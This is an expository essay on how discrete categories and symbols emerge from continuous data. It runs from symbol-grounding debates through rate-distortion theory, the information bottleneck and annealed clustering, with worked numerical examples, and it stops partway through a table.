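# How discrete concepts arise from continuous statistics in learning systems

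## Symbols, categories and what a category must preserve

Discrete concepts are categories such as *cat*, *red* or the consonant *b*. Each person has a finite number of them, each concept covers a very wide range of inputs, and people combine them freely into sentences and plans. The inputs, such as light intensity, sound pressure and temperature, vary continuously, and between any two shades of red there is a third. A brain or machine that learns categories from such data turns continuous inputs into discrete concepts. Psychologists, philosophers, information theorists and engineers have all studied this process, often with little contact with one another.

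Discretisation, or quantisation, replaces a continuous input with one of finitely many symbols. A human retina has over 100 million receptors, each responding many times a second. The word "cat" summarises their output very briefly, but discards a great deal of detail, including the cat's posture and the light in the room. Whether that loss matters depends on what the summary is for, and most of the mathematics below makes this dependence exact.

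### Sub-symbols and symbols

The continuous side of the problem is usually called subsymbolic, a term from Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988). Connectionist models are networks of simple units, each carrying a number and influencing its neighbours through weighted connections. Smolensky called the activity of a single unit a subsymbol. A concept corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, not to any single unit, and each unit takes part in many such patterns. In his example, a network that turns English verbs into their past tenses, the word "go" is a large pattern over units for minute phonetic features, such as a rounded sound between a frontal one and a back one.

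Such patterns are vectors, so some lie closer together than others, and the network's generalisations depend largely on these distances. Symbols in a logical formula have no degrees of closeness, so two tokens are either the same or different. Smolensky also hypothesised that a complete and exact description of intuitive thought exists only at the level of the units, and that any description in terms of concepts will be incomplete, informal or approximate. He did not claim to have proved this. If he was right, the categories an observer finds in a network are approximations, and it matters how good they are.

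In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) defined a symbol system strictly, as a set of arbitrary tokens that explicit rules combine and recombine purely by their shape, and that has a consistent interpretation as a whole. A computer program fits this definition, but its interpretation seems to come from the people who read the tokens. Harnad compared this to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to other entries and never to the things the words refer to. The symbol grounding problem is how tokens could get their meaning from anything other than more tokens.

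His own sketch of a solution starts from the senses. "Iconic" representations are analogue copies of sensory input, and they are enough to judge how alike two horses look. "Categorical" representations, one level up, keep only the features that reliably separate horses from whatever a viewer might confuse with them. A name attached to a categorical representation is an elementary symbol, and other symbols can inherit its grounding. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes could identify a zebra at first sight after learning that a zebra is a horse with stripes.

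Harnad thought the learner has to find the features that distinguish categories, probably with feedback about the correct names. In a world of bold natural gaps, he argued, the icons alone might be enough, but in ours they "blend continuously" into one another. He also held that names form a symbol system only when rules combine them into propositions. Until then they are "an inert taxonomy". Many later writers use "symbol" more loosely, to mean one of a finite set of distinct states that a system uses to stand for many different inputs and can reuse in new combinations.

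### Clusters as symbols

Harnad left the mechanism open, suggesting only that a connectionist network might learn the features. Franklin (1996), in *How a neural net grows symbols*, proposed cluster analysis, the family of statistical methods that sort unlabelled points into groups of near neighbours. Each experience is a point in a space whose dimensions are measurable features, so similar experiences lie close together. If the cat experiences form one dense cloud and the dog experiences another, a clustering algorithm can find both clouds without being given their names and label each point by its cloud. The label is discrete although the points are not, and it has meaning in terms of the data because it picks out a region of them. Franklin concluded that clusters are discrete summaries with "all the properties of symbols".

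Franklin argued that a thinking system needs symbols for fiction, in a wide sense that includes expectation, planning and inference about the past. A thermometer's reading tracks the temperature and in a thin sense represents it, but a thermometer cannot represent a winged horse or tomorrow's traffic. To do that, a mind has to recombine pieces of earlier experience, so it must first have divided experience into pieces. A thermometer has no such pieces, and Franklin thought the same was true of the trained networks of his day, which were useless outside the task they had learned. Clusters would supply the pieces, and because clusters can contain smaller clusters, they would also supply hierarchies. For example, a cat is a kind of animal because the cat cluster is a subset of the animal cluster.

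A tree of labelled clusters is a taxonomy, which by Harnad's standard is still not a symbol system. Franklin's paper ends by naming the use of the labels in rules as the next task. Clustering alone therefore does not provide "all the properties". When the clouds exist, it does provide a finite set of labels tied to data, the part of the problem for which Harnad had given no mechanism.

Franklin also made the stronger claim that any solution to the grounding problem must be some form of cluster analysis. Whether this is a substantive claim depends on what counts as clustering, which his paper describes both broadly and narrowly. In the broad description, clustering is any procedure that groups points so that similarity, by any measure, is higher within groups than between them. Suppose points are spread evenly along a line and we cut the line in the middle. Two points in the same half are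 on average closer together than two points in different halves, so the cut counts as cluster analysis even though the data contain no clusters. This definition makes the claim nearly true by stipulation. In the narrow description, a cluster is a mass of neighbouring points reasonably well separated from the others. The claim is substantive in this sense, but Harnad's remark about categories that blend into one another counts against it.

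Franklin also asked that the reduction from experience to symbols lose "as little information as possible", but he did not specify what the information should be about. That omission matters more than the choice of clustering algorithm, and information theory provides a way to correct it.

### Entropy, mutual information and sufficiency

Let $X$ be the input and $Y$ the thing to predict from it, such as the word that a stretch of sound belongs to. The uncertainty about $Y$ before any input arrives is its entropy,

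$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y),$$

which comes in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.469 bits, because the outcome is mostly predictable. After the input arrives the uncertainty is usually smaller. Averaged over inputs, what remains is the conditional entropy $H(Y|X)$, and the reduction is the mutual information,

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

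Martínez, in *The Information-Processing Perspective on Categorization*, glosses the quantity in terms of yes-or-no questions: it is the drop in the number of questions that one expects to need to find out one variable, once one knows the other. It is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. (For continuous inputs the sums over $x$ become integrals.)

Now let $T$ be a category that a system computes from $X$ alone, without a separate look at $Y$. Then

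$$I(T;Y) \le I(X;Y).$$

This is the data-processing inequality. Anything that $T$ reveals about $Y$ it owes to $X$, so no amount of clever sorting can add information that the input lacked. As Shamir, Sabato and Tishby, in *Learning and Generalization with the Information Bottleneck*, note, the two sides are equal only when $T$ is a sufficient statistic for $Y$. Sufficiency means that someone who knows the category gains nothing further about $Y$ by looking at the input again:

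$$p(y|x) = p(y|t)\quad\text{for every input } x \text{ in category } t.$$

A category of this kind is a sufficient category. But sufficiency alone cannot explain why categories exist, because the raw input is always sufficient too. A learner that only had to preserve information would never categorise anything, so there must also be some penalty for keeping detail.

### The price of detail

Rate-distortion theory, which goes back to Claude Shannon, makes the cost explicit. One chooses a rule $p(t|x)$ for assigning inputs to symbols so as to minimise

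$$I(X;T) + \beta\,\langle d(x,t)\rangle.$$

The first term is the rate, the fewest bits per input that a description of this quality requires. In the second term, $d(x,t)$ is the distortion, a penalty for replacing input $x$ with symbol $t$, and the angle brackets denote an average. A common choice of distortion is the squared distance between the input and a point that represents the symbol. The weight $\beta$ sets how heavily distortion counts relative to the rate. The categories are soft because each input is assigned to symbols with probabilities. Hard categories are the special case in which each input has a single symbol with probability 1.

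Martínez illustrates the trade-off with a fair coin, where the distortion is the fraction of tosses that the receiver gets wrong. Reporting every toss correctly takes 1 bit per toss. With no bits, the receiver can only guess and is wrong half the time. At half a bit per toss, the lowest possible error rate is about 0.11.

The theory gives the best code for any distortion measure, but it does not specify which measure to use. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, regarded this as its main weakness, because choosing the measure arbitrarily amounts to choosing arbitrarily which features matter. In their example, a transcript of speech has orders of magnitude less entropy than the sound wave but can preserve all the words. A squared-error penalty on the wave would also penalize errors in reproducing the speaker's pitch and the hum of the room. Martínez gives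 an example from golf. If only a ball's distance from the hole matters, the best categories are rings around the hole, and balls on opposite sides of the green can belong to the same category.

Tishby and his co-authors replaced the distortion with a target. The information bottleneck chooses $p(t|x)$ to minimise

$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y),$$

which means compressing $X$ as far as possible while keeping what it reveals about $Y$. The target does the work that the distortion did before. With the transcript as $Y$, the method keeps what distinguishes words; with the speaker's identity as $Y$, the same recordings yield different categories. At $\beta = 0$ everything falls into one category, and Shamir and colleagues point out that a single category remains optimal all the way up to $\beta = 1$, since $I(T;Y)$ can never exceed $I(X;T)$. As $\beta$ rises further, finer divisions can start to pay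 for themselves. The number of categories is thus a result of the trade-off, where many clustering methods need someone to fix it in advance.

The form of the solution is the most informative part. Tishby and colleagues showed that the best assignment satisfies

$$p(t|x) \propto p(t)\,\exp\!\big(-\beta\, D[\,p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y|t)\,]\big),\qquad D[p\|q]=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the distribution $q$ approximates $p$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical. The minimisation produces this divergence without anyone choosing it in advance, and it appears where rate-distortion theory has its distortion. An input belongs to a category to the degree that the distribution of $Y$ given the input matches the distribution of $Y$ given the category, and the input's position in its original space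 has no direct role.

The method requires the joint distribution $p(x,y)$, which a learner can only estimate from a sample. For discrete variables, Shamir and colleagues proved a bound on the error in estimating $I(T;Y)$ for a given assignment to categories. The bound grows mainly with the number of categories and does not depend on the number of possible inputs, which can even be infinite. Besides being compact, coarse categories therefore have a statistical advantage, because a modest sample is enough to tell how useful they are.

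### The loss from grouping inputs

For hard categories the loss has a simple exact form. Let $T = f(X)$, so that each input has one category. The chain rule for mutual information splits what $X$ and $T$ jointly reveal about $Y$ in two ways:

$$I(X,T;Y) = I(X;Y) + I(T;Y|X) = I(T;Y) + I(X;Y|T).$$

Since $X$ already determines $T$, the category adds nothing to the input, and $I(T;Y|X) = 0$. What remains is

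$$I(X;Y) - I(T;Y) = I(X;Y|T) = \sum_x p(x)\,D\big[\,p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y|f(x))\,\big].$$

The left side is the information about $Y$ that the grouping destroys. *Optimal Kullback-Leibler Aggregation via Information Bottleneck* (2013) calls this "relevant information loss". The right side is the average divergence between the forecast from the input and the forecast from its category. A category's forecast is the average of its members' forecasts, weighted by how often each member occurs. No term in the sum can be negative, so the loss is zero exactly when all the inputs in each category give the same forecast.

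For example, let the input $X$ be $a$, $b$, $c$ or $d$ with equal probability, and let $Y$ be 1 with probability 0.9 after $a$ or $b$ and 0.1 after $c$ or $d$. Overall, $Y$ is 1 half the time, so $H(Y) = 1$ bit. Once the input is known, 0.469 bits of uncertainty about $Y$ remain, so $I(X;Y) = 1 - 0.469 = 0.531$ bits. Different groupings of the four inputs preserve very different amounts of this information.

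| Grouping | Bits kept about the input, $I(X;T)$ | Bits kept about the target, $I(T;Y)$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input separate | 2 | 0.531 | 0 |
| $\{a,b\}$ and $\{c,d\}$ | 1 | 0.531 | 0 |
| $\{a,b,c\}$ and $\{d\}$ | 0.811 | 0.172 | 0.359 |
| $\{a,c\}$ and $\{b,d\}$ | 1 | 0 | 0.531 |
| All inputs together | 0 | 0 | 0.531 |

Grouping like with like halves the description length and loses no predictive information. Pairing each 0.9 with a 0.1 also uses one bit, but the forecast for both categories is then an even chance, which is no better than having no categories. The identity gives the same number, since the divergence of a nine-to-one forecast from an even one is $0.9\log_2 1.8 + 0.1\log_2 0.2 = 0.531$ bits.

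This calculation doesn't depend on where the inputs lie. Suppose they are positions on a line, with $a$ next to $c$, then a wide gap, then $b$ next to $d$. An algorithm that clusters by distance will find two perfect clusters and lose all the information about $y$. Suppose instead that $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ stand in that order at equal spacing. There are now no clusters, but there are still two sufficient categories, with the boundary between $b$ and $c$. Asoodeh and Calmon (2020), in *Bottleneck Problems*, draw the same distinction between clustering by the similarity of $p(y|x)$ and geometric clustering, and remark that people usually prefer the geometric kind when the data have natural distances. That preference is reasonable if nearby inputs tend to have similar consequences, which is often true but not always.

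Franklin could reply that his broad definition of cluster analysis allows any measure of similarity, so it includes grouping inputs by their forecasts. That is fair, and it probably saves his stronger claim as literally stated, but it means giving up the idea that clusters in the sensory data make symbols possible.

The test is demanding because finitely many categories can be sufficient only if the inputs give finitely many different forecasts. (The same criterion, with past sequences as the inputs and the future as the target, defines the causal states of a random process.) If $p(y|x)$ changes smoothly with $x$, every finite set of hard categories loses some information, and the best one can hope for is a small loss. Categories can also fail the test without causing more mistakes. Suppose the four probabilities are instead 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, and the first two and the last two are grouped.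 The best guess about $Y$ is right 75% of the time with or without the grouping, but the grouping loses 0.091 of the 0.280 bits of information, about a third. The lost information distinguishes confident forecasts from doubtful ones, which matters to a system that weighs risks but not to one that only has to name the more likely outcome.

*Optimal Kullback-Leibler Aggregation via Information Bottleneck* searches for a grouping with a greedy algorithm, which minimises the information lost at each step but does not guarantee the smallest possible loss at the end. A real learning system might likewise hold categories that are worse than the best available, so the existence of a good grouping does not show that the system has found it.

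Two questions therefore arise about any system that turns continuous input into categories. The first is whether the categories come from gaps in the data, from a target that divides inputs where the data have no gap, or from the way the system is built. The second is how much of $I(X;Y)$ is preserved in $I(T;Y)$ for an explicitly specified $Y$.

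## Two clusters on a line: when a finite code is the best code

The simplest case of categories in continuous data is two clusters of points on a line. Each point starts at $+2$ or $-2$ with equal probability and then receives Gaussian noise of variance 0.25 (standard deviation 0.5). The clusters overlap so little that a cut at zero puts only about 3 points in 100,000 on the wrong side. The overall variance is 4.25, of which the distance between the clusters contributes 4 and the noise 0.25. Two is obviously the right number of categories here, so the example can be used to check whether an algorithm finds them and whether it would have given a similar answer without the clusters.

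### From k-means to annealing

The k-means algorithm places $k$ centres to minimise the average squared distance from each point to its nearest centre. It starts from arbitrary centres and alternates two steps, assigning every point to the nearest centre and then moving each centre to the mean of its points. Neither step can increase that average, so the algorithm always settles, though sometimes on a poor arrangement. In *Deterministic Annealing for Clustering, Compression, Classification, Regression, and Related Optimization Problems*, Rose (1998) attributed the poor arrangements to each point influencing only its nearest centre, so that a better arrangement farther away has no effect on the outcome.

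With one centre, the error on the two clusters is 4.25. A second centre reduces it to 0.25, which is the noise. A third splits one cluster in half and reduces the error to 0.17, and a fourth reduces it to 0.09. The second centre reduces the error about fifty times as much as the third, so a person looking at these numbers would stop at two. The algorithm has no such rule and returns as many centres as the user specifies.

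A Gaussian mixture model describes the density of the data as a weighted sum of bell curves. The usual fitting method, expectation-maximisation (EM), alternates between computing the probability that each point belongs to each curve and using those probabilities to update the curves. Once the curves are centred at $\pm 2$ with variance 0.25, a point at $x$ belongs to the right-hand curve with probability $1/(1+e^{-16x})$. This probability is 0.83 at $x = 0.1$ and 0.9997 at $x = 0.5$, so category membership is uncertain only in a narrow strip around zero.

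Deterministic annealing makes the degree of softness adjustable. Mavridis and Baras (2021), in *Online Deterministic Annealing for Classification and Clustering*, write its cost as $F = D - TH$, where $D$ is the average squared error, $H$ is the entropy of the assignments and $T$ is a "temperature" that rewards indecision. For fixed centres $m_j$ the best assignment is

$$p(j|x) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-m_j)^2}{2s^2}\right),\qquad s^2 = T/2,$$

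and each centre then moves to the mean of all the points, weighted by these probabilities. This is EM for a mixture whose curves have equal weights and a common variance fixed at $s^2$. The algorithm starts with a large temperature variance $s^2$ and lowers it slowly, using the centres from each temperature as the start for the next.

While $s^2$ is large, all the centres sit on top of one another at the mean of the data. To see when they separate, put two centres at $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$, very close to the mean at zero. A point at $x$ then belongs to the right-hand centre with probability of about $\tfrac12 + \epsilon x/2s^2$. The weighted mean of all the points gives the centre's new position,

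$$\epsilon' \approx \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[x\,(\tfrac12 + \epsilon x/2s^2)\big]}{1/2} = \epsilon\,\frac{4.25}{s^2}.$$

At $s^2 = 5$, each round shrinks the gap to 85% of its size, and the centres merge again. At $s^2 = 4$, each round widens it by about 6%, so even a tiny disturbance drives them apart. The centres therefore split when $s^2$ falls below 4.25, the variance of the data. In several dimensions, the threshold is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, the variance along the direction in which the data spread most. The centres separate along that direction. Bonnaire, Decelle and Aghanim (2020) describe this split in *Cascade of Phase Transitions for Multi-Scale Clustering* and call it a phase transition, by analogy with physics, because the number of distinct centres changes at a definite temperature.

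Below the threshold the two centres settle at $\pm m$, where $m = \mathbb{E}[x\tanh(mx/s^2)]$, and the average squared error is $4.25 - m^2$. The table below gives numerical values for the example, with the mutual information between a point and its category in the last column.

| Temperature variance $s^2$ | Centres | Average squared error | Bits per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.25 and above | both at 0 | 4.25 | 0 |
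| 4 | ±0.77 | 3.66 | 0.10 |
| 3 | ±1.58 | 1.76 | 0.49 |
| 2 | ±1.90 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 1 | ±1.99 | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| 0.25 | ±2.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

As $s^2$ goes to zero, the assignments become hard and the procedure turns into k-means. *K-Means as the Zero-Temperature Limit of Normalized RBF Assignments* (Felix Arredondo, Ucan Puc and Astengo Nouguez, 2026) shows that, after minimising over the assignments, the annealed objective differs from the k-means error by at most $2s^2\log k$ per data point. In the paper's experiments, slow cooling removed the dependence on the starting centres for fifteen of sixteen datasets.

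If the algorithm has more than two centres to place, the extra ones coincide with the first two until $s^2$ falls to 0.25. Each cluster, whose own variance is 0.25, then becomes unstable in the same way as the full dataset did. Bonnaire and colleagues' experiments show how to tell a split within a cluster from one that separates real clusters. They gave 25 centres to data with five clusters and tracked, for each centre, the ratio of the local variance of its points to $s^2$. The ratio rises towards one during cooling. If the centres then separate to cover two real clusters, the local variance drops and the ratio falls, but if they split inside a single cluster, the ratio passes one and keeps rising because the centres are now fitting random fluctuations within the cluster.

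### Why two points are optimal here

So far the two centres are only what certain algorithms produce. Rate-distortion theory, which asks for the fewest bits at a given average error, can determine whether any other code would do better. Let $q(t)$ be the distribution of the reproduction points, the values that stand in for the data. It may be concentrated on a few points or spread continuously along the line. With squared error, the best assignment of inputs to reproduction points has the same exponential form as above, except that each point also carries its weight $q(t)$. (In the example the two weights are equal, so the annealing solution is unaffected.) Substituting that assignment into the objective leaves a problem in $q$ alone:

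$$\min_q\; -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\int q(t)\,e^{-(x-t)^2/2s^2}\,dt.$$

Up to a constant, this is the average negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian mixture whose components all have variance $s^2$. The best code is therefore the best-fitting such mixture, with any number of components allowed, even a continuum.

At $s^2 = 0.25$ the fit can be perfect, because the data are two points blurred by Gaussian noise of that variance. No other $q$ produces the same density after the same blur, so the optimal code is the two points $\pm 2$.

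When $s^2$ is below 0.25, a perfect fit still exists, because Gaussian noise of variance 0.25 can be written as the sum of two independent Gaussian parts with variances $s^2$ and $0.25 - s^2$. The optimal $q$ consists of two bell curves, each with variance $0.25 - s^2$, and the blur adds the remaining $s^2$. This code is continuous because, once the allowed error is smaller than the noise, the code has to describe part of the noise, which has no preferred values to serve as symbols.

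Above 0.25 no perfect fit is possible, since each component is already wider than the heaps. The optimal $q$ must then satisfy a condition on the function

$$g(t) = \int p(x)\,\frac{\varphi_s(x-t)}{(q*\varphi_s)(x)}\,dx,$$

where $\varphi_s$ is the Gaussian density of variance $s^2$ and $q*\varphi_s$ is the fitted mixture. The value of $g(t)$ tells whether moving a little weight to $t$ would improve the fit. At the optimum $g(t) \le 1$ everywhere, with equality at every point the code uses. For these data $g(t)$ tends to zero far from the heaps, because the tails of the data are thinner than those of the components. It is also an analytic function, so if it equalled 1 at infinitely many points within a bounded stretch it would have to equal 1 everywhere. The code can therefore use only finitely many points.

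Counting the zeros of $1 - g(t)$ limits the number of centres. Apart from a positive factor, $1 - g(t)$ is a Laplace transform of a function that changes sign only where the fitted mixture and the true density cross, and such a transform has no more zeros than the function has sign changes. Two symmetric mixtures of this kind cross at most four times, so $1 - g$ has at most four zeros. At each of the two centres, $g$ touches 1 with zero slope, which gives $1 - g$ a double zero. These double zeros account for all four, so there cannot be a third centre. Two points are therefore optimal from 0.25 up to 4.25. From 4.25 upwards, a single point at the mean satisfies the condition, in agreement with the stability calculation.

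The boundaries are the same in terms of the allowed error $D$. As the table shows, the error equals $s^2$ up to 0.25 and again at 4.25, and is smaller than $s^2$ in between. The best code has two points for an allowed error from 0.25 up to 4.25, and is continuous for anything smaller.

A theorem that Rose proved in 1994 provides a check. As *Rate-Constrained Simulation and Source Coding IID Sources* (2010) restates it, the optimal reproduction distribution under squared error is continuous only when the "Shannon lower bound" holds with equality, and otherwise it is discrete. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2016) give this bound together with an upper one. For data with variance $\sigma^2$ and an allowed error $D$ below it,

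$$\tfrac12\log_2\frac{\sigma^2}{D} - D\big[\,p\,\|\,N(0,\sigma^2)\,\big] \;\le\; R(D) \;\le\; \tfrac12\log_2\frac{\sigma^2}{D}.$$

The lower bound is exact when the data are the sum of two independent parts, one of them Gaussian with variance $D$, and *Benefiting from Disorder* (2007) notes that it is exact only then. The data in the example can be split this way exactly when $D \le 0.25$, so the theorem and the derivation agree. At $D = 0.25$ the bound is exact but the code is still discrete. This is consistent with the theorem, because an exact bound is necessary for a continuous code but not sufficient. The theorem is also weaker than the derivation above, since a discrete code could in general have infinitely many separate points. The guarantee of finitely many points, originally due to Fix, applies to sources confined to a bounded interval, and Gaussian noise is unbounded.

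The bounds also show what the two categories are worth. At $D = 0.25$ the upper bound is 2.04 bits, which is what a single Gaussian of the same variance would need. The two heaps need 1.00. The difference of 1.04 bits is the divergence of the data from that Gaussian, which is how *Shannon Bounds for Quadratic Rate-Distortion Problems* (2024) interprets the gap in general. (These rates assume that many points are coded together. A code that handles one point at a time can need more.)

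### Discrete codes without clusters

A finite code can be optimal even for data without clusters, so an optimal finite code is not evidence of clusters. Two other sources with the same variance of 4.25 show this.

A single Gaussian with variance 4.25 is the sum of two independent Gaussians, however the variance is divided between them, so the lower bound is exact at every allowed error $D$ below 4.25. In that range, the optimal code is a Gaussian with variance $4.25 - D$, and no finite set of points is optimal. Once the allowed error reaches 4.25, the optimal code is a single point at the mean.

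Next take a uniform source, with points spread evenly between $-3.57$ and $3.57$. It has no gaps or peaks, but its optimal code is discrete and finite at every error below 4.25 because the source has edges. Adding Gaussian noise to anything spreads it over the whole line, but the uniform density is zero beyond both ends, so the uniform source can't be a sum with a Gaussian part. *Benefiting from Disorder* uses this argument for any source that occupies only part of the space. The reproduction points are positioned relative to the edges, and nothing in the interior of the data marks their locations.

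| Source, variance 4.25 | First split in annealing | Error left by two k-means centres | Share of variance removed | Optimal code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two heaps | 4.25 | 0.25 | 94% | Two points for $0.25 \le D < 4.25$, continuous below |
| Single Gaussian | 4.25 | 1.54 | 64% | Continuous for all $D < 4.25$ |
| Uniform | 4.25 | 1.06 | 75% | Finite for all $D < 4.25$ |

Annealing splits all three sources at the same temperature, because the threshold depends only on the variance. k-means with two centres cuts all three at zero, returns two equal groups, and removes most of the variance in each source. So getting clusters from an algorithm is not evidence that the data contain them. The uniform source has no clusters, yet discrete symbols are still the most efficient description of it under squared error, which weakens the narrow reading of Franklin's claim that symbols must come from clusters.

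The sources do differ in how long two points remain optimal as more detail is required. For the two heaps, they remain optimal while $s^2$ falls from 4.25 to 0.25, a factor of 17. For the uniform source, a numerical check of the condition on $g$ indicates that a third point appears at about $s^2 = 1.4$, a factor of 3. For the Gaussian, there is no range of $s^2$ over which two points are optimal. How long a solution persists is therefore better evidence for clusters than whether it exists, and one method for counting categories relies on this persistence.

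### How many categories

Still and Bialek observe in *How many clusters?* that the trade-off between detail and bits does not determine the number of clusters. More clusters always describe the data at least as well and always take more bits, and neither rate-distortion theory nor the information bottleneck favors one point on the trade-off curve over another. They resolve this by noting that the curve assumes a known distribution, while a learner has only a sample.

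Suppose the learner groups objects $x$ by the distribution of some measurement $v$ that each object produces. With few measurements, two identical objects will have slightly different histograms, and a clustering that separates them appears to gain information about $v$. For hard clusters Still and Bialek calculated the leading term of this spurious gain and subtracted it:

$$I_{\text{corr}} = I_{\text{emp}} - \frac{K_v}{2\ln 2\; N}\,N_c.$$

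Here $N_c$ is the number of clusters, $N$ the total number of measurements and $K_v$ the number of bins in the histograms. Each added cluster increases the uncorrected information by less than the one before, but increases the correction by the same amount. The corrected curve therefore has a peak or at least a plateau, and its position is taken as the number of clusters.

Their first test used 50 objects. Each object's measurements came from a Gaussian with one of five variances and were sorted into a histogram of 100 bins. With an average of one measurement per bin and object, the correction was 0.014 bits per cluster and the method found four clusters. With two or more per bin, it found the correct five. In a harder test, all the Gaussians had variance 1 and the five means were only 0.2 apart, so neighbouring distributions overlapped almost completely. The method still found five clusters,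 given 2,000 measurements for each of 20 objects. When it failed, it always reported too few clusters. It also returned a single cluster for data from one Gaussian and for data from a uniform distribution, a case in which many methods fail.

That last result does not conflict with the discrete code for the uniform source. Still and Bialek grouped objects by their distributions, and if all the objects share one distribution, whatever its shape, nothing distinguishes them. The code for the uniform source instead has to preserve the position of each point.

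Still and Bialek also make explicit that their method seeks the largest number of clusters that the data can resolve, which equals the true number only when a true number exists and the sample is large enough. They applied it to points scattered around a ring, where $x$ and $v$ were the two coordinates. The distribution of $v$ changed gradually with $x$, so the number of clusters reflected the resolution of the data, not a count of natural kinds. The best number grew roughly as $N^{2/3}$ up to a few thousand points and then levelled off at about 25, half the number of bins they had used for $x$, as the ring's symmetry would suggest.

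Strouse and Schwab (2016), in *The deterministic information bottleneck*, changed the objective instead. The ordinary information bottleneck measures the cost of categories by $I(X;T)$, which equals $H(T) - H(T|X)$. The second term is the randomness of the assignment, and because it enters with a minus sign the method rewards it. One can make $I(X;T)$ zero by putting every input in a single category, but also by scattering every input at random over a hundred categories. In their first runs the ordinary method consistently did the latter. Strouse and Schwab dropped the reward and minimised

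$$H(T) - \beta\, I(T;Y).$$

The solution assigns each input to the single category $t$ with the largest value of $\log q(t) - \beta\,D[\,p(y|x)\,\|\,q(y|t)\,]$, where $q(t)$ is the share of inputs already in the category. These hard assignments follow from the objective, not from an added constraint. The term $\log q(t)$ gives larger categories a higher score, so small ones tend to empty out and the algorithm uses fewer categories than it was given. On random distributions with 256 inputs and 32 target values, the new method did about as well as the old one on the old objective and far better on the new one. It also ran two to five times faster.

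Applying this to points in space requires a target. *The information bottleneck and geometric clustering* (Strouse and Schwab, 2017) uses location, so a point's category should preserve information about where the point is. The paper replaces each point with a small Gaussian cloud so that neighbours overlap. Without the clouds, any two points at different locations would have completely different distributions, and the method would put every point in its own category. The width of the cloud is a free parameter, and it introduces the notion of nearness. An earlier attempt by Still, Bialek and Bottou to derive k-means from the bottleneck left out this step, and Strouse and Schwab showed that further errors in the algebra had reintroduced the missing distances.

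With the clouds in place, they ran the method for many values of $\beta$ and plotted the information preserved against $H(T)$. A clustering that stays optimal over a wide range of $\beta$ produces a kink in this curve, and the size of the kink is the angle

$$\theta = \frac{\pi}{2} - \arctan\beta_{\min} - \arctan\frac{1}{\beta_{\max}},$$

where $\beta_{\min}$ and $\beta_{\max}$ are the ends of the range. A solution that is optimal from $\beta = 1$ to $\beta = 10$ has a kink of about 39 degrees, and one that survives only from 1 to 1.2 has about 5. The test selects the number of clusters with the largest kink. It measures the same kind of persistence that separated the two heaps from the uniform source, with $\beta$ in place of the temperature.

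Strouse and Schwab tried it on four synthetic datasets:

- Three equal, evenly spaced Gaussian clusters gave by far the largest kink at three, over a wide range of cloud widths.
- When two of the three clusters lay much closer together, the answer was three at width 2 and two at width 8, with the two solutions about equally good at width 4.
- Five unevenly spaced clusters gave five at widths 1 and 2 and two at width 8.
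- A single Gaussian gave no marked kink at any width.

The single Gaussian is an important control, since k-means would have divided it. The experiments did not include uniform data, which is the harder control because its optimal codes are discrete at every level of detail. The second and third results show that the answer depends on the cloud width. That is reasonable, since two nearby clusters look like one from far enough away, but the user still has to choose a scale instead of the number of clusters that k-means requires.

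The same parameter connects the method to the older ones. In the limit of unlimited data and very narrow clouds, the method's boundary between two equally common clusters matches that of a Gaussian mixture model. In one example with a round and an elongated cluster, the boundary moved towards the k-means boundary when the clouds were wide, though Strouse and Schwab caution that this need not happen in general.

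Some later work has the user choose the number of clusters instead of finding it automatically. *Sparse clustering via the Deterministic Information Bottleneck algorithm* (Costa, Papatsouma and Markos, 2026) adapts the method to data in which only a few of many variables distinguish the clusters. It adjusts $\beta$ during the run so that no cluster empties, which keeps the number of clusters fixed at the user's choice. In 192 simulated settings, its average agreement with the true clusters was 0.88, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.91 for a version of k-means designed for the same problem.

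## Replacing a measurement by a symbol: how much prediction survives

The codes for the two heaps had to preserve each point's position, but often only a label matters, such as which heap a point came from. Let the label $Y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let the measurement $X$ be $2Y$ plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. This produces the same two heaps as before. The category $T$ records only whether $X$ is positive or negative.

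### A cut through a noisy measurement

The cut puts a share $e = 0.0000317$ of the points on the wrong side. Both kinds of error are equally likely, so the category keeps $I(T;Y) = 1 - h(e) = 0.9995$ bits, where $h(e)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $e$. Numerical integration gives 0.9999 bits for the full measurement, so the cut loses about 0.0004 bits.

If the means move to $+0.5$ and $-0.5$, one standard deviation from the cut, and the noise stays the same, the error rate rises to 15.9%. The category then keeps 0.369 of the 0.486 bits in the full measurement, or 76%, so it is still useful even though no gap separates the two groups. Two equally common Gaussians with the same spread produce two peaks only when their means are more than two standard deviations apart. Here they are exactly two apart, so the data form a single peak with a flat top.

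The missing quarter is lost because the cut no longer separates confident forecasts from doubtful ones. The probability of the label $+1$ given the measurement $x$ is $1/(1+e^{-4x})$, which is 0.60 at $x=0.1$ and 0.98 at $x=1$. The cut replaces both values with 0.84, the average over the positive side. In the first example, nearly every forecast was already close to 0 or 1, so averaging changed almost nothing.

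If the means move even closer to the cut, the share of information that survives falls further, but only to a limit. When they lie a small distance of $a$ standard deviations from the cut, the measurement contains about $a^2/(2\ln 2)$ bits. The error rate of the cut is about $\tfrac12 - a/\sqrt{2\pi}$, which leaves about $a^2/(\pi\ln 2)$ bits, or $2/\pi$ (64%) of the information. *Information-Distilling Quantizers* (Bhatt, Nazer and colleagues, 2018) notes that a single cut never keeps a smaller share in the symmetric Gaussian case, however noisy the measurement is.

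A few more categories recover most of the loss. These are the figures for means at $\pm0.5$:

| Categories | Cuts at | Bits kept about the label | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.369 | 76% |
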